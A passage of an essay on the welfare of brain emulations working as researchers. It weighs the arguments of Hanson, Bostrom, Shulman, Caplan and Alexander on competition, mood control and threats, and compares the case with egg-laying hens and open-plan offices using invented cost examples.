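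Operators may still end up with tolerant people for other reasons. Such people volunteer more readily, work longer hours, and cause less trouble. They might also be less easily distracted, and the discussion in *Superintelligence 18* concerns this possibility. One participant argued that emulations who cared about luxury would lose out to others who were indifferent to it and gave the job all their attention. The reply was that surroundings must not be too distracting but can still be luxurious. That seems right for a comfortable chair and a quiet garden, but it seems weaker for a researcher whose main pleasure is dinner with friends, because the dinner takes two hours whatever it costs to render.

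### Whether competition wears welfare away

Bostrom (2017) extends the argument from surroundings to moods in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considers an economy in which unregulated owners of emulations seek the highest return, and he expects them to be able to adjust the emulations' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. How happy the emulations are would then depend on which mood earns the most, and it would be a mistake to predict this by imagining how we would feel in their place.

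That mood might be joyful eagerness, in which case Bostrom thinks life could be close to paradise. It might also be a sullen or anxious fixation on doing the job without errors. He doubts that people's happiness today is a good guide to which it would be, though most people report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show companions that one was healthy and well regarded, and an employer might have no use for that display. He claims only that nobody knows the gloomy possibility to be false.

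Bostrom agrees with Hanson about the scenery, however. Because virtual reality can be fairly cheap, he imagines emulations working in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, in comfortable clothes and without insects. An emulated researcher could still be anxious all day on a beautiful terrace, and spending more on the terrace wouldn't help her. Mood control could also weaken the case for the terrace. If an operator can make a researcher equally productive in a bare room by adjusting her brain, p₀ rises to equal p₁, and then even $30 an hour is worth saving. Bostrom recommends keeping a way for someone to intervene if things go badly, and perhaps a way to die for emulations whose lives have become permanently worse than not existing.

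Selection could produce such changes without anyone wanting them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that in a perfectly competitive market even a modest advantage in productivity would let one lineage of emulations outbid the others for hardware, until the others could no longer afford to run. If some alteration made emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. To find such alterations, he suggests, operators could try different training methods, or the software equivalents of drugs and surgery, on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. He expects most experiments with the equivalents of drugs and surgery to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

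Competition would remove convincing surroundings faster if they cost more relative to the hardware that runs each copy. Suppose two groups of copies are equally productive, but only one has convincing surroundings, and each group keeps spending all it earns on making more copies. The group without surroundings starts with 1% of the market. If the hardware for each copy costs $40,000, that group would need about 12,000 rounds of reinvestment to reach 99%, and almost any other difference between the groups would decide the outcome long before then. If the hardware costs $30, it would need about 13 rounds. Hanson also expects wages up to about four times the cost of the hardware, which would leave plenty to pay for surroundings.

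Employers could gain much more by using spurs than by cutting back on surroundings. Shulman estimates that spurs, each started from the emulation's most productive state, might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Competition would therefore put much more pressure on how long a researcher lives than on her surroundings. Shulman thinks this pressure could defeat national regulation, because a country that restricted spurs might fall behind one that didn't. A rule requiring decent surroundings would be easier to keep, since it would add only 0.075% to costs while brains were expensive.

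Alexander fears that this kind of pressure leads to an economy that grows without benefiting anybody. In *Book Review*, he imagines a battery company that raises its profits at each step as it replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Eventually its shareholders are banks run by software, and its only customers are the trucks that carry raw materials to other factories. He sees emulations as an early stage of this process. He expects employers to give them something like a permanent dose of stimulants, and worries that employers could control the reward centres of their brains. A worker in that condition would do the same work in any surroundings.

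In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander values leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as fully human. Hanson finds this ironic because he considers Alexander one of the most human and most productive workers he knows. This is a good defence of people who love their jobs, but it doesn't answer the worry about reward centres, because nobody else controls how much Alexander enjoys his work.

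### Whether productive workers need tolerable conditions

Caplan suggests that operators would threaten researchers with hunger, pain, grime and sudden death, and would carry out the threats to make them credible. Surroundings could then become part of the punishment. An operator might give every researcher a garden and put those who missed a target in a dark room for a week. The dark room would be meant to frighten researchers, so the price of rendering the garden would be irrelevant.

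In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labour. Employers who want people to be creative, think carefully or take the initiative mostly use other methods. He thinks the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and threats of pain are not what motivates them.

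Caplan responds in Econlib (2016) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He accepts that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive, but says the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, not to maximise output. Other slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats, he argues, because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who kills everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill nine in ten. The owner of a thousand copies of one person would know what to expect from each, and could set a threat that rarely had to be carried out.

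The Soviet bomb is a single case, and spies had supplied details of the American design, so fear can't fully explain the project's success. Caplan's objection to Hanson's evidence is still fair. It also applies to Hanson's analogy, because today's most productive people can leave a bad employer and mostly live in comfortable homes. We can't infer from their success how much worse they would do in a bare room they couldn't leave.

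Much of the disagreement between Caplan and Hanson is about what kind of person would be copied. Caplan checked 23 quotations from Hanson's book and judged about 80% of them wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four of the quotations, counts 12 disagreements among the other 19, and traces half of the 12 to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. He replies that the most productive people he knows aren't, and asks Caplan for published evidence that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. Hanson's argument is stronger for research, since a person who never disagrees with anyone would make a poor colleague on a team looking for flaws in an AI system's plan. Caplan's docile workaholic might still do very well at checking code.

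### Hens and the price of floor space

Caplan compares docile emulations to farm animals, and egg farming shows how little space competition can leave for creatures that can't escape. The European Union used to require at least 450 square centimetres of cage per laying hen. A 1999 directive raised this to 550 from 2003, which is less than the area of a sheet of A4 paper. It also banned plain cages from 2012 and required at least 750 square centimetres per hen in the furnished cages that remained legal.

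Crowding can reduce the number of eggs each hen lays and still raise the profit from the building. A shed that holds 10,000 hens at 550 square centimetres each has room for about 12,220 at 450. The larger flock lays more eggs in total unless each hen lays 18% fewer. Because the extra hens also have to be fed, crowding stops raising profit at a smaller drop than that. In the following invented example, a hen normally lays $20 worth of eggs a year and costs $15 to buy and feed, and the building costs $40,000 a year.

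| Space per hen | Eggs per hen | Hens | Profit from the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 cm² | Normal | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 450 cm² | 3% fewer | 12,220 | About $13,800 |
| 450 cm² | 5% fewer | 12,220 | About $8,900 |

At these prices, crowding hens is profitable until each hen lays about 4.5% fewer eggs. The loss of eggs gives farmers a reason to provide some space, but much less than hens need to be comfortable. A farmer who provided more would have higher costs than his neighbours. A legal minimum removes this disadvantage because it applies to everyone who sells under the same rules.

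A farmer gains more by crowding hens than an operator would by cutting the surroundings of researchers with expensive brains. Taking 100 square centimetres from each of four or five hens makes room for another hen. If each brain cost $40,000, the operator would have to remove the surroundings of more than 1,300 researchers to pay for one more. If each brain cost $30, removing one researcher's surroundings would pay for another researcher, and the operator would be even more tempted than the farmer. Cheap distilled emulations that still needed a room would be the most similar to caged hens.

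Eggs are also much easier to judge than research. A hen's unhappiness doesn't lower the price of her eggs, but advice about what an AI should value is worth less if the adviser's judgement has suffered. A minimum cage area is simple to enforce because an inspector can measure it, but nobody yet knows what an inspector should measure in a virtual office.

### Offices without walls

Open-plan offices are a closer match in one way, because their occupants do skilled work that is hard to measure. In *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (2018), Ethan Bernstein and Stephen Turban studied the headquarters of two large companies before and after they removed walls or cubicles. Employees wore sensors that recorded when they were facing each other and talking. Time spent face to face fell by about 70% at both companies, although open offices are meant to increase it, and employees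 sent each other more email.

The break-even formula also works for a partial saving. As an invented example to show the scale, suppose an employee costs $200,000 a year, and moving her into an open-plan office cuts the cost of her space from $12,000 to $6,000. The move pays only if she loses less than 2.8% of her output, or about 17 minutes of a ten-hour day. A careful employer would want good evidence of that before moving her, but few employers can measure the output of an engineer or a lawyer to within 3%, while the saving in rent is easy to see.

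Bernstein and Turban measured contact between employees, not their output, so their result doesn't prove that either company lost money. But executives at one company told them that productivity had fallen by its own measures. Employees who talked less may also have concentrated more, or they may have been avoiding conversations that the whole floor could overhear.

The 70% figure can't be used to predict how an emulated researcher would behave, because open-plan offices expose people to too much noise and too many colleagues, while a bare room gives them too little of everything. Office workers also go home in the evening and can look for another job. In the invented example, the open-plan office's saving on space is nearly 40 times as large a share of the total cost as the saving from stripping an emulated researcher's room. Rendering costs could therefore hardly explain bare rooms for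 $40,000 emulated brains, even though rent can explain a good part of the popularity of open offices.

The managers' mistake is the part most likely to recur. They could walk through the new office every day but still needed sensors to learn that their employees had stopped talking to each other. The operator of a virtual office could put the walls back in minutes at almost no cost, but might see only the researchers' messages and not know that anything was wrong.
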